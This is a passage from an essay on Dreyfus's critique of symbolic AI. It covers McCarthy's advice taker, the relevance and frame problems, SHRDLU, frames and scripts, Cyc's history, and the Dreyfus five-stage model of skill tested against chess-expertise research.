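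His main example was McCarthy's proposal for an "advice taker", a program that would reason with sentences in a formal language and improve when people told it things. One of its sentences meant "I am at home in situation *s*", and McCarthy defined a situation as the complete state of affairs at an instant. Dreyfus objected that being at home isn't a physical state. People can be at home while out in the backyard, and someone who has bought a house but not yet moved the furniture in can stand in the living room without being at home.

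Bar-Hillel had made a similar complaint years earlier, and *Foundations of scientific research (Foundations of Research Activities)* (2012) reprints McCarthy's reply. McCarthy said he used the symbol "at" as a convenient reminder of the relation between a place and a smaller place within it, and wasn't trying to formalise the English phrase. He also agreed that his paper rested on unstated philosophical assumptions. He said that any program that learns from experience has some epistemology built into it, but that epistemology was less clear than programming, and he hoped successful programs would help clarify it. Dreyfus's claim that nobody in the field articulated or questioned its assumptions is therefore too sweeping.

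McCarthy was free to give his symbol a narrower meaning than the English words have. But the advice taker was supposed to take advice from people, who would say "at home" and mean all that the phrase normally means. Somebody would still have to write the rules that connected the ordinary meaning to the symbol's narrower one.

Symbolic AI doesn't need facts to be independent. If a block is red all over, it isn't green all over, and a programmer can add a rule for that connection. The approach needs only that people can state enough of what matters in separate expressions whose meanings stay fixed while the program uses them. These expressions can mention the context, as McCarthy's did with the symbol *s*.

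Dreyfus also argued against this weaker claim. Which facts are relevant depends on the context, but a program can recognise a context only from facts. To pick out those facts, it would need a broader context, and so on without end. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum proposed starting from the broadest context, the culture that speakers share, and working down. Dreyfus replied that a programmer would then have to specify the significant features of human life in general, and that nobody can select these without some particular interest as a guide. Dreyfus's 1965 paper described the same difficulty as a circle, in which a program would have to settle the meaning of every word before it could settle the meaning of any.

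Not every circle of this kind is vicious. Suppose that *x* is 1 plus half of *y*, and *y* is 1 plus half of *x*. Nobody can work out either number first. But someone who starts by guessing that *y* is 0 gets 1 for *x* and then 1.5 for *y*. The next round gives 1.75 and 1.875, and further rounds bring both numbers closer to the correct answer, 2. A program could similarly guess that a story is about a family, read "pen" as "playpen", and drop the guess if a secret agent turned up in the next sentence.

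Dreyfus suggested that people carry their expectations over from one situation to the next, and he admitted that giving a computer a baby's first reflexes and letting it learn "might be a way out". But he objected that nobody in AI was trying this and that it wasn't clear how fixed reflexes could develop into flexible understanding. These are reasons to doubt that the field would solve the problem soon, but not that it could ever be solved. Guessing and revising also requires a large stock of possible contexts and a way to find the right one, which is the commonsense knowledge problem in another form.

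### Where the assumptions came from

Dreyfus thought that researchers found these assumptions self-evident because philosophers had been stating them for two thousand years. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks Euthyphro for a standard that would show which actions are pious. Dreyfus read this as the first demand for rules that leave nothing to judgement. Hobbes equated reasoning with calculation, and Leibniz later tried to assign numbers to concepts. In one of Leibniz's schemes, if "animal" is 2 and "rational" is 3, then "human", meaning rational animal, is their product, 6, and anyone can confirm that all humans are animals by checking that 2 divides 6. He expected people to settle their disputes by calculating. He thought that even the unwritten skills of craftsmen were more complicated theories that someone could write down. In the *Tractatus*, the young Wittgenstein described the world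 as a set of atomic facts that independent propositions can state. Dreyfus and Dreyfus later called the symbolic school the heir to this rationalist tradition.

Wittgenstein later became the harshest critic of his own early book. He came to think that people rarely use words according to strict rules, and that the things a word applies to need not all share any one feature. They may be like members of a family, some of whom share a nose and others a way of walking. Dreyfus inferred that no list of features can define such a group, because a new member can always resemble the others in a slightly new way.

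Dreyfus took from Heidegger the idea that people encounter things as parts of their activities before they consider them as objects with properties. To see something as a chair is to understand how it fits in with other furniture, the shape of our bodies and the fact that we get tired. Dreyfus denied that a programmer could add these to a list as further facts, because each makes sense only as part of a way of life that includes the others.

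The history is less tidy than Dreyfus made it. Williams found parts of it "downright amazing", because Plato repeatedly said that nobody could reduce the empirical world to determinate rules. Descartes also fits poorly. Dreyfus called machines "perfect Cartesians", but in the same paper he quoted Descartes's argument that no machine could contain enough separate mechanisms to act in all the circumstances of life as reason enables us to. More importantly, the origins of an idea don't show that it is false. Physicists since Galileo have explained motion by treating objects separately and applying exact laws to them, and Dreyfus agreed that this works. His history may explain why people accepted the assumptions so easily, but he needed his other arguments to show that they were wrong to accept them.

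### What the critics answered

Papert wrote his draft, subtitled *A Budget of Fallacies*, at MIT in January 1968, so he was answering Dreyfus's papers and not the book. He complained that Dreyfus combined three separate claims: that there is a limit to what computers can do, that research had stagnated, and that the limit lay not far beyond what programs could already do. Papert argued that proving a limit exists doesn't help researchers unless they know where it is. He joked that Dreyfus recognised no number between "twenty" and "enormous". He thought Dreyfus should have asked how well computers could play chess, not whether they could, and he objected that Dreyfus drew conclusions about every possible digital computer from the small machines of the 1950s.

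Papert's most serious charge was that when one method failed, Dreyfus inferred that no method could succeed. For example, Dreyfus wrote as though a computer could find an item in a long list only by checking the entries one at a time. Programmers already had better methods, such as hash coding, which uses the item itself to calculate where to look. By 1972 Dreyfus mentioned hash coding himself and allowed that such techniques might one day give programs quick access to vast stores of facts. He now put more weight on the objection that quick access is not much use to a program that can't tell which facts are relevant.

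Dreyfus wrote as if a machine needed the whole human world or nothing, but Williams suggested that researchers might separate some abilities from the rest, or match the intelligence of a simpler animal. Dreyfus replied in a 1974 letter that intelligence "is not a piecemeal affair". In his view, a computer that answers questions about toy blocks but has no concept of giving, needing or wanting was not even slightly intelligent. Williams answered that he understood the point but had seen no convincing reason for it. MYCIN's later success partly supported each of them. The program worked without understanding anything else about human life, but there was no sign that a collection of such programs would add up to general intelligence.

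Newell, one of Dreyfus's original targets, discussed the dispute in his 1983 history of the field. He took Dreyfus's central objection to be that nobody can successfully break down the context of human action into discrete elements, and he said that the published replies had not engaged with it. This is true of much of Papert's draft, where he says he will have little to say about Dreyfus's picture of human beings. It is less fair to Williams, who discussed the objection but mostly showed that Dreyfus hadn't proved it.

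Practitioners today often dismiss Dreyfus for another reason. Their usual answer, according to *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026), is that they no longer use rules because neural networks learn from data. This may be a good defence of current AI, but it abandons GOFAI, since someone who has stopped writing down facts and rules doesn't need to show that human understanding consists of them.

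## Common sense and the problem of relevance

In 1960, Bar-Hillel used the sentence "The box was in the pen" to argue that no machine could translate ordinary prose well without human help. In his example, John has been looking for his toy box and finally finds it in the pen. The reader knows that "pen" means a playpen because a toy box is too big to fit in a fountain pen. A dictionary doesn't include the sizes of these objects, and Bar-Hillel thought the idea of also giving a machine a universal encyclopedia was too fanciful to discuss. Dreyfus later used the example to argue against rules in general.

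Even an encyclopedia would not have been enough, as Haugeland explained to Pagondiotis. A program can easily store the sizes of boxes, playpens and fountain pens, but it has no way to find out that size matters here, rather than price or colour. It could try combinations of stored facts until one settled the question, but 1,000 facts form almost 500,000 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three. An earlier sentence can also change the answer, as the spy film did in Dreyfus's version. Haugeland's example was "They never found the microfilm. The box was in the pen." Everything the program has stored about toy boxes is still true, but this box may be tiny. Haugeland called this the problem of relevance, and judged that AI's results on it were "never better than dismal" over a generation of work from about 1970.

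In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, the third edition of his book, Dreyfus (1992) distinguished three problems that people treat as one under the name of common sense: how to organise everyday knowledge so that a program can draw inferences from it, how to state skills as facts, and how to bring relevant knowledge to bear. Solving one need not help with the others. A program might have a well-organised store of facts about boxes and pens and still not find the right one in time. As before, Dreyfus offered no proof that the problems were unsolvable, only a record of attempts that had all met unexpected difficulties.

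### Microworlds

A program can avoid the problem of relevance if its domain is small enough for it to check everything. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, written at MIT around 1970, controlled an arm in a simulated scene with a table, blocks, pyramids and a box. A user could tell it to find a block taller than the one it was holding and put it into the box. SHRDLU analysed the grammar of the sentence, looked up which block the arm was holding, compared its height with the others, and took "it" to mean the taller block. It then worked out which objects it had to move first. It could also answer questions such as whether a block can support a pyramid.

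Each step used a complete list of the objects, with their shapes, sizes, colours and positions. "It" could refer to only a handful of things, and nothing off the table could affect the answer. Minsky and Papert acknowledged in 1970 that almost any statement about such a world would be false if applied to the real one. But they expected to learn from simple models and then enrich them, much as physicists start with frictionless planes.

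SHRDLU's handling of the word "own" illustrates what went wrong. A user could tell the program which blocks he owned, and it would answer questions about them correctly. But Gracilla (1993), in *Two Approaches to Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Herbert Simon's remark that the program's test of whether something is owned "is simply whether it is tagged 'owned.'" Owners can lend things, sell them and complain when someone takes them, so a better program would need to deal with promises, money and theft, none of which has anything to do with stacking blocks. Physicists can usually add friction to a frictionless model as one more term and keep the rest, but a programmer who wanted to add ownership to the blocks world would have to bring in a large part of human life.

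Dreyfus concluded that a microworld isn't a small world. People speak of the world of the theatre or the university, but someone who enters one already understands buying, promising and waiting in line. Such subworlds elaborate a shared world, and combining them doesn't produce it. This explains why programmers couldn't just join microworlds together, although it doesn't rule out a program that starts with the shared world and adds the specialised ones later.

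The strategy survived in a more useful form as expert systems. In his lecture *Why Symbolic AI Failed*, Dreyfus (1998) described these as programs for areas where common sense isn't needed, and gave MYCIN as an example. That is slightly too simple, since MYCIN relied on the common sense of the doctor using it.

### Frames and scripts

Minsky, with frames, and Schank, with scripts, tried to put shared knowledge of the world into the program. Eugene Charniak, a student at MIT, had been trying to write a program that could answer questions about stories for small children. In one story, it is Jack's birthday, and Penny and Janet go to the store to get presents. Janet decides on a kite. Penny tells her not to, because Jack has a kite and "will make you take it back".

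The story never states that the presents are for Jack or that the kite would be one of them. A frame for birthday parties can supply both facts. In a simplified version, the program starts with the defaults in the middle column and fills in the column on the right as it reads.

| Slot | Default | In the story |
|---|---|---|
| Guest of honour | Whoever has the birthday | Jack |
| Guests | Friends | Penny and Janet |
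| Present | Something the guest of honour will like | A kite |
| Who receives it | The guest of honour | Jack |
| Where it comes from | A shop | The store |

This frame can't handle Penny's last remark. The kite she mentioned most recently is the one Jack already has, so a program that follows the usual guideline for pronouns will conclude that Janet has to return Jack's old kite. A four-year-old knows that Penny means the new one. The program needs a rule like "people don't want two of the same thing". Dreyfus asked which frame that rule belongs in, since it isn't especially about birthdays, kites or presents. The rule also has exceptions, such as dollar bills, marbles and cookies, and those exceptions have exceptions of their own, since a child can have too many marbles.

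A programmer can add any one of these rules in a few minutes, and some program could have handled the kite. But the next story will need a rule that nobody thought of, and the more rules there are, the harder it is to say when each one applies. Today's language models usually interpret such pronouns easily, but they don't do it by filling in frames.

Schank's scripts worked in a similar way for sequences of events. If John goes to a restaurant, asks the waitress for coq au vin, pays and leaves, a program with a restaurant script can infer that he ate the chicken. Gracilla points out that it can even cope with surprises. If a gun goes off and John bangs his knee on the table, the program can already infer from the script that his legs were under it. Expectations like these save a great deal of searching, which was a real advance on the General Problem Solver. But the program first has to pick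 the right script. A health inspector who hasn't come to eat might also walk into a restaurant, ask the waitress about the coq au vin, pay for a coffee and leave. Schank conceded that scripts suit stylised situations and can't handle completely novel ones.

Minsky was at first untroubled by the amount of knowledge involved. He wrote that the list of facts "is not endless. It is only large." In his 1992 book, Dreyfus gave Minsky's estimate as ten million facts, but in the notes from Houston he gave it as 100,000. By 1982 Minsky was telling a reporter that AI was one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on.

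### The frame problem in logic

McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem in 1969, when they were working out how a program could use logic to predict the results of its actions. The problem is unrelated to Minsky's frames. One of their examples was a person who looks up a telephone number to make a call. A programmer can write an axiom stating that someone who looks up a number then knows it, but this doesn't imply that the person still has a telephone. A logical system derives only what its axioms imply, so the programmer has to add that looking up a number doesn't change whether someone has a telephone, even though it seems obvious.

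Suppose a program deals with 50 actions and 100 facts that can change. That makes 5,000 pairs of an action and a fact. If each action changes two facts, the programmer needs 100 axioms for what changes and 4,900 for what doesn't. Adding one new action would require about 98 more axioms for what it doesn't change. To prove that a lamp is still on after ten unrelated actions, the program must take ten steps, and then do the same for every other fact it needs.

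An obvious remedy is a single default rule, that everything stays as it was unless there is a reason to think otherwise. Ordinary logic doesn't allow such a rule, because adding a premise never invalidates a conclusion that already follows. In everyday reasoning, however, someone who hears that Pingu is a bird will assume that Pingu can fly, and will drop the assumption on learning that Pingu is a penguin. In the late 1970s researchers began to develop "nonmonotonic" logics, which allow a program to withdraw conclusions in this way. McCarthy's version, circumscription, has the program assume that there are no more exceptions than the known facts require. If every change counts as an exception, the program should conclude that things stay the same wherever possible.

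In 1986 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott, both at Yale, found a simple story for which this doesn't work. Fred is alive and a gun is unloaded. Someone loads the gun, waits a moment and shoots Fred. The program has axioms that loading the gun makes it loaded and that shooting a loaded gun at Fred kills him. Everyone expects Fred to die. That version has two changes, since the gun becomes loaded and Fred stops being alive. In another version, the gun becomes loaded, mysteriously becomes unloaded during the wait, and then does Fred no harm. This also has two changes. Neither version contains an unnecessary change, so the default rule gives no reason to prefer the sensible one, and the program can't conclude that Fred is dead.

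The Yale shooting problem was a serious blow because nonmonotonic logic had been invented partly for this purpose. McDermott had been a prominent supporter of the logical approach, but in 1987 he published a long argument against it. Others proposed that the program should assume changes happen as late as possible. This gives the right answer about Fred, since his death comes later than the unexplained unloading of the gun. Henry Kautz then described a man who parks his car, comes back after two nights and finds it gone. A program that assumes changes happen as late as possible will conclude that the car was stolen on the second night, though there is no evidence for this.

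Raymond Reiter published a better solution in 1991, building on work by several others. Instead of stating what each action leaves alone, the programmer writes one axiom for each fact, listing everything that can make it true or false. Reiter called these successor-state axioms. If *do(a, s)* is the situation that results from action *a* in situation *s*, and the gun holds one bullet, the axioms for Fred's story are:

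Loaded(*do(a, s)*) ↔ *a* = load, or [Loaded(*s*) and *a* ≠ shoot]

Alive(*do(a, s)*) ↔ Alive(*s*) and not [*a* = shoot and Loaded(*s*)]

The gun is therefore loaded after an action if the action loaded it, or if it was already loaded and the action didn't fire it. Waiting doesn't fire the gun, so it stays loaded, and by the second axiom the shot kills Fred. The mysterious unloading is impossible because it isn't on the list. A program with 100 facts and 50 actions now needs 100 successor-state axioms and about 50 more stating when each action is possible, or about 150 instead of 5,000.

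The drawback is that the programmer has to list every way each fact can change. If somebody might take the bullet out, the axiom has to include that. Murray Shanahan's *Solving the Frame Problem* (1997) made the approach more flexible. In his system, a fact holds if some earlier event made it true and no event since then has made it false. Before working out what persists, the program assumes that the only events and effects are the ones it has been given, so it can't infer an unreported unloading that would leave Fred alive. If it later receives a report of another event, it revises its conclusions. Shanahan extended the method to simultaneous actions and to continuous change, such as a sink filling with water. The frame problem is solved in its narrow form, as the problem of stating briefly in logic what doesn't change.

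### Why relevance is still a problem

Jerry Fodor, the philosopher who proposed Mentalese, thought that the logicians had solved the wrong problem. To make the point, he defined a particle as a "fridgeon" whenever his refrigerator is switched on. Switching it on turns every particle in the universe into a fridgeon. So the rule that an action leaves most facts unchanged holds only if the program's facts are of a sensible kind. Reiter's method can deal with fridgeons in a single axiom, so they don't break the logic. But they show how much depends on the person who chose the vocabulary, and nobody has a formal test for whether a vocabulary is sensible.

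Fodor also argued that anything a person knows might turn out to bear on anything else. A discovery in botany could affect a theory in astronomy, if somebody thought of a way to connect them. A program can't search everything, and it has no way to determine in advance where to stop. Fodor's pessimism is striking because he supported the symbolic picture himself, believing that thinking is computation over inner sentences.

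In a 1984 paper, Dennett told a story about a robot whose spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so the robot pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The robot knows this but doesn't infer that the bomb will come out with the battery. Its designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions. The bomb explodes while this robot is still proving that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but it sits outside the room ignoring thousands of irrelevant ones, one by one, until the bomb goes off. Axioms like Reiter's would save the second robot most of its proofs about wall colour, but they wouldn't make the first robot consider the bomb.

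Dennett's *When Philosophers Encounter Artificial Intelligence* raises the same worry about time. It describes a machine approaching the edge of a cliff. The machine must retrieve what it knows about gravity, impact and brakes, and prove that it ought to stop, before it goes over. But Dennett was less pessimistic than Fodor. He thought the mind might be a collection of clever shortcuts, and that the way to find out was to build things and see which failed.

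Dreyfus agreed that programs couldn't solve the broad problem but denied that people solve it. In his view, people with enough experience of rooms don't notice the dust unless they are there to clean, so they don't need to search a store of facts and discard the ones about dust. If he is right, know-how settles what is relevant before any calculation could begin. People may also do much less computation than Fodor's argument requires, since they often overlook relevant facts, and a machine need only do about as well as they do. Shanahan and the psychologist Bernard Baars later suggested that many specialised processes in the brain might work in parallel, each responding to what concerns it, so that no central process has to check everything.

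McCarthy defended the logical approach in a 1996 review of Dreyfus's book for the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. He objected that Dreyfus had called the research programme degenerating without showing much knowledge of its recent literature. He spoke only for the logical branch of symbolic AI, which he had founded, and argued that work on nonmonotonic reasoning had advanced it. Slow progress didn't surprise him. He had already written in *Reply to Dreyfus's* (1986) that the programme looked difficult when he proposed it in 1958, and that he had always expected AI to be a hard scientific problem.

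The history of the frame problem is good evidence for McCarthy's use of logic. Researchers stated a difficulty precisely, somebody refuted an early solution with a three-step story, and better solutions followed within a few years. It is hard to find such clear progress in the work on scripts. But the stories involved only one gun and one turkey, and researchers had already left out everything irrelevant. To find out whether logic could handle the rest of common sense, somebody would have to write that knowledge down.

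### Cyc

In 1984 Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist who had taught at Stanford, set out to give a computer common sense. He moved to a research consortium in Texas to build Cyc, whose name comes from "encyclopedia", but his team soon concentrated on what encyclopedias leave out because every reader already knows it. One of Lenat's examples was that when George Bush is in Washington, so is his left foot. Lenat expected Cyc to need 10,000 to 100,000 times as much knowledge as a typical expert system. People would enter it by hand until Cyc had enough knowledge to read ordinary texts. Cyc would then learn by reading, and eventually run its own experiments. At first Lenat thought it would begin to read in about ten years.

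Cyc's knowledge consists of assertions in a logical language. To record that John gave Mary a book, someone creates a token for the event and adds separate assertions for the giver, the receiver and the object, so they can always add the date or place later. Many assertions are defaults, like the one about birds. Assertions also belong to contexts, which Cyc's builders called microtheories. "Socrates is alive" can be true in the context of 450 BC and false in a later one. Assertions in different contexts could therefore conflict without making Cyc as a whole contradictory, and programmers didn't have to find one description of the world that was right for every purpose.

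Few people in the field expected Cyc to work. Dennett wrote that most of the field's opinion-setters thought it would be unimaginative at best, and that many wanted to abandon it because it required person-centuries of labour. "But the project is funded," he added, "and we shall see." In a television series around 1992, Lenat said that Cyc was going well and had a 60 percent chance of success. Dreyfus, who appeared as his opponent, felt that he himself had come across badly. He wrote that unless he could show that Cyc was doomed, people could dismiss his talk of a degenerating programme as a report on a passing fashion.

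Dreyfus's best-known argument against Cyc was about gifts. The anthropologist Pierre Bourdieu had studied a society in which someone who receives a gift must later give a different one in return. Handing back an identical object at once is an insult. How long to wait and what to choose are matters of style, and members of the culture usually just see what is right. Dreyfus inferred that knowing what a gift is can't be separated from knowing how to give one, and that a list of the features of gifts would be useful only to a stranger to the culture.

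Lenat had a partial answer, which was that Cyc only had to understand stories about people giving presents, not give them itself, and a well-informed stranger can do that. A programmer could also enter Bourdieu's rule about delay, since Bourdieu had written it down. Dreyfus replied that people sometimes give a new kind of gift, or give one on a new kind of occasion, and everyone recognises afterwards that it was exactly right. Such gifts appear in stories too, and a database of past practice wouldn't contain them.

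Lenat hoped that Cyc would deal with novelty by analogy. If two things had some unexplained similarities, the program should look for more. Dreyfus objected that any two things are similar in an indefinite number of ways, so the program would need to know which similarities matter before it started. He borrowed Searle's example of the sentence "Sally is a block of ice", which makes sense even though no literal property of ice is both true of Sally and able to explain the remark.

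Dreyfus also predicted that programs would have trouble as they grew, because a program with more facts has more to search. People find the relevant facts more easily as they learn more about a subject. Lenat agreed that this was a danger. He planned to wait until Cyc became slow, find out what extra knowledge people use to narrow the search, and add it. Dreyfus thought that rules about which facts to use would just be more facts to search through.

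On this point he was only partly right. By 1990 Cyc had about 20 specialised reasoning modules, and it eventually had more than 1,000, each fast on one type of problem. The modules posted their results where the others could use them, much as in Shanahan and Baars's proposal about the brain. The most general module was so slow that Cyc ran faster without it, and the team switched it off in 2010. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, reported that Cyc could reason in real time in a very expressive logic, but most of that speed came from people noticing what was slow and writing new modules. Adding knowledge had also become laborious, and specialists had to solve the problem of relevance for Cyc. By 2010 there were over 20,000 contexts, and a trained specialist could take several minutes to decide which one a new assertion belonged in.

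### What became of Cyc

Lenat (1995) reported in *CYC* that after a person-century of work the system had about 100,000 concepts and a million handmade axioms. That same year he turned the project into a company, Cycorp. By 2001 it had taken about 500 person-years and $50 million. In *Cyc*, an obituary for the project, Liu puts the final figures at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million.

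Cycorp found customers. Between 2004 and 2008 it built the American government a terrorism database of more than 200,000 assertions about groups, people and attacks. When Lenat announced that Cyc was more or less complete, MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) described its use at the Cleveland Clinic. Doctors there could ask it to find patients who had bacteria after a particular heart operation, and it was supposed to explain step by step why it had chosen each one. This was valuable work, though a good expert system joined to a database might have done much of it. According to the published account of the Cleveland system, users had to assemble their questions from fragments that Cyc offered.

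At a demonstration for the Defense Department in about 2001, an engineer told Cyc that they would be discussing anthrax. Cyc prompted him to specify whether he meant the bacterium, the disease or the heavy metal band. It had all three meanings, just as Bar-Hillel's imaginary machine would have had both meanings of "pen", but it left the choice to a person. A prompt was better than a wrong guess, but few people at a military briefing would have needed to ask.

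Cyc never learned to read on its own. Lenat died on 31 August 2023. Erdem (2023), in *Douglas B. Lenat*, quotes his advice that anyone with even a 2–10% chance of dramatically changing how the world works should take it. Admirers praised the attempt more than the result. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, called him the first person to try really hard to make symbolic AI work. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, called Cyc a magnificent experiment but said he had never managed to use it. Liu was much harsher, finding no evidence that Cyc had general intelligence and blaming Cycorp's secrecy for making matters worse.

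That secrecy makes Cyc difficult to judge. In 2015 Marcus and Ernest Davis, who had some sympathy for the approach, complained that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc could do. Outside researchers therefore couldn't tell whether its assertions were wrong, badly organised or simply hard to use. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that the closed system may be one reason Cyc had so little influence on other research. An open project or a different design might have done better, so this one failure, though very expensive, can't show that no symbolic program will ever have common sense.

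Cyc's record counts heavily against Lenat's own theory. In the early 1990s he expected Cyc to start learning mainly by reading once it had about ten million facts, the same number that Dreyfus attributed to Minsky. Cyc passed ten million and then twenty million, and people were still checking what went in. If lack of knowledge had been the main obstacle, Cyc should have shown some sign of the change by then. Lenat had named a figure in advance and was wrong about it, though supporters can always say that the real threshold is higher.

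It is less certain that Dreyfus was right about the reason. He said that common sense is largely know-how, which no set of facts can capture. Cyc's builders kept running into a more specific obstacle, which was that they couldn't reliably translate ordinary English into Cyc's logical language. Translating Bar-Hillel's sentence correctly already takes common sense, which suggests that this isn't a separate problem about language, although someone who thinks that all common sense can be written down could regard it as one. Lenat had expected the knowledge in Cyc to make reading possible, but in his last paper he and Marcus proposed combining Cyc with a large language model, which could work out what "pen" meant and leave Cyc to reason about the box.

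## Skill, the body and knowledge that is not stated

Dreyfus expected Cyc to fail because he thought common sense consists mostly of know-how. Philosophers contrast know-how, which is practical skill such as being able to swim, with knowledge of facts, such as that the pool closes at nine. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle used a regress much like Wittgenstein's to argue that doing something intelligently can't always depend on consulting a rule first.

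Brain damage can also leave a person able to learn new skills but not new facts. In 1962 the psychologist Brenda Milner described a patient, later identified as Henry Molaison, who could no longer form lasting memories of facts or events after an operation for epilepsy. Over three days he practised tracing a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror. He made fewer mistakes each day, although he didn't remember having done it before. His improvement doesn't show what form the skill took, which might have been a pattern of connection strengths or a set of rules he couldn't report.

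### The argument from skill

Dreyfus admits that for years he couldn't justify his suspicion that a program can't store know-how as facts and rules. He credits his brother Stuart with the missing argument. The argument is that everyday understanding is mostly skill at dealing with things and people. Skilled people no longer follow the rules they learned as beginners, and there is no reason to think they follow other rules instead, so facts and rules can't capture everyday understanding.

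Even if the argument's premises are true, a program might still use rules to match a skill that people exercise without them. Chess is a good test because psychologists have studied chess players for decades and anyone can see who wins.

### From novice to expert

The brothers first set out their account of skill in a report for the US Air Force, *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1980). The examples below come from Stuart Dreyfus's later summary, *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* (2004).

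| Stage | Driver | Chess player |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Changes to second gear when the speedometer reaches 10 | Always exchanges pieces if the ones captured are worth more than the ones lost |
| Advanced beginner | Changes up when the engine sounds as if it is racing | Recognises a weakened king's side and attacks it |
| Competent | Weighs speed, road surface and urgency on a bend, then decides whether the car is going too fast | Chooses a plan, such as attacking the king, and ignores whatever doesn't bear on it |
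| Proficient | Feels that the car is going too fast, then decides how hard to brake | Sees at once that it is time to attack, then calculates how |
| Expert | Eases off and brakes by the right amount without comparing options | Sees the move |

A novice's rules mention only things someone with no experience can recognise, such as a number on a dial. Nobody can define the sound of a straining engine in those terms, so the advanced beginner has to learn it from examples. By the third stage, the learner can recognise far more than anyone could attend to, and has to choose a plan without knowing whether it is the right one. Stuart Dreyfus thinks people get past this stage only if they care how their choices turn out. He cites Patricia Benner's study of student nurses, in which trainees who avoided emotional involvement stopped improving and eventually burned out.

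Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, argued that people who once learned a rule for tying their shoelaces must still be following it unconsciously. Dreyfus replied that this is like claiming that a cyclist who learned with training wheels must now be using invisible ones. He was right that the way someone learned a skill doesn't reveal how it works now, but this also means it can't support his own view that the rules are no longer used.

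### Rules that practice makes fast

Two symbolic theories of the mind explain how a beginner's rule could disappear and leave other rules in its place. In ACT-R, which the psychologist John Anderson developed, a beginner stores an instruction as a fact, and general-purpose rules retrieve it and work out what to do. A learner driver recalls "second gear at 10", reads the dial, compares the numbers and moves the lever. With practice, ACT-R combines these steps into a new rule that goes straight from the speed to the lever without retrieving the instruction. Soar, which Newell built with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom, learns when it gets stuck. It searches for a solution and stores a rule linking that kind of situation to the result, so it doesn't have to search next time.

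If people learn like this, experts will act quickly and find it hard to explain what they do, as the Dreyfus brothers observed. The training-wheels joke is a good objection to Feigenbaum, who thought that the original rule survives, but not to Anderson or Newell.

In *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992) gave several reasons for rejecting the idea that experts follow unconscious rules. They argued that experts are much faster than beginners who solve problems step by step, that expert systems fall short of real experts wherever the two can be compared, and that neural networks can behave somewhat intelligently without applying a theory of their subject. Speed is no evidence against compiled rules, which are meant to be fast, and MYCIN's trial shows that rules can match specialists on at least one narrow task. Neural networks are better evidence, because they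 show that a system can be skilled without rules, though not that people are. The brothers conceded that the opposing view was "not provably mistaken".

### What chess players see

In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon tested a chess master, a good club player and a beginner. Each looked for five seconds at a position from a real game, with about 25 pieces on the board, and then tried to set it up from memory. On the first attempt the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When the experimenters scattered the pieces at random, all three placed only a few correctly, so the master didn't have a better memory in general.

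Chase and Simon also had the players copy a position that stayed in view, and recorded when they glanced back at it. The pieces a player placed after a single glance tended to be related, for instance because one defended another. Chase and Simon called these groups chunks, and concluded that the master remembered more pieces because his chunks were larger. They tested only three people, but others have repeated the main result many times. A later review by Gobet and Simon found that strong players keep a small advantage even on random boards, perhaps because a few familiar patterns occur by chance.

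These experiments support the brothers' view that experts recognise a great deal at a glance. Stuart Dreyfus cites an estimate that an expert can tell apart roughly 100,000 types of position. But Simon saw no conflict with symbolic AI, because a rule can have a pattern as its condition, such as "if this pattern is on the board, consider that move". Gobet later wrote a symbolic program, CHREST, that stores chunks in this way and reproduces human results on real and random positions.

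The brothers objected that a theory of stored patterns has to explain what makes a new position similar to an old one. Comparing boards square by square is not enough, because two positions that differ by one pawn can need completely different plans, and two positions can be alike with no piece on the same square. This is less of a problem for chunks, which depend partly on how the pieces are related, but nobody had written down a measure of similarity that matched a grandmaster's judgment.

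### How much experts think

Chess players also calculate, and the five-stage model is weakest on this point. The encyclopedia article *Dreyfus model of skill acquisition* reports that Gobet and the psychologist Philippe Chassy found no evidence that people pass through distinct stages, and a lot of evidence that experts often solve problems slowly, for example by looking ahead in chess.

Early research seemed to support the brothers' view. The Dutch psychologist and chess master Adriaan de Groot asked grandmasters and weaker tournament players to think aloud. He found little difference in how far ahead they looked, but the grandmasters considered better moves. Bruce Burns (2004) found that results from blitz tournaments, in which players have less than 5% of the usual time, accounted for up to 81% of the variation in the players' ratings.

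The other 95% of the time still helps, though. Blitz results can predict who is strongest even if everyone plays better with more time. Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst (2003) compared games by the same grandmasters at different speeds and found more and larger mistakes in the faster ones. Jerad Moxley and colleagues (2012) used a chess engine to compare the first move a player mentioned with the one the player finally chose. The final choice was usually better for both experts and weaker players, even on easy problems.

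The Dreyfus brothers ran an experiment with Julio Kaplan, an international master. He played a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move while adding up numbers that he heard at about one per second. Stuart Dreyfus reports that Kaplan "more than held his own", and takes this to show that Kaplan was playing without analysis. But adding numbers may not have occupied the part of the mind that chess needs. Trevor Robbins and colleagues (1996) found that players' memory for positions and choice of moves hardly suffered when they had to keep repeating a word, but got worse when they had to tap out a pattern on a keypad. The effect was about the same for strong and weak players.

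Hubert Dreyfus had said in a note that grandmasters check a move before playing it and look at alternatives if they have time. *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition*, by Stuart Dreyfus and the philosopher B. Scot Rousse (2021), also describes a kind of deliberation peculiar to experts, and adds a sixth stage, mastery, for highly motivated people. These qualifications answer part of the criticism. They also make the model less distinctive, since Simon agreed that experts recognise promising moves and then check them. The evidence does count against Stuart Dreyfus's claim in 2004 that an expert normally "does not even think".

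### Mac Hack and what Dreyfus had claimed

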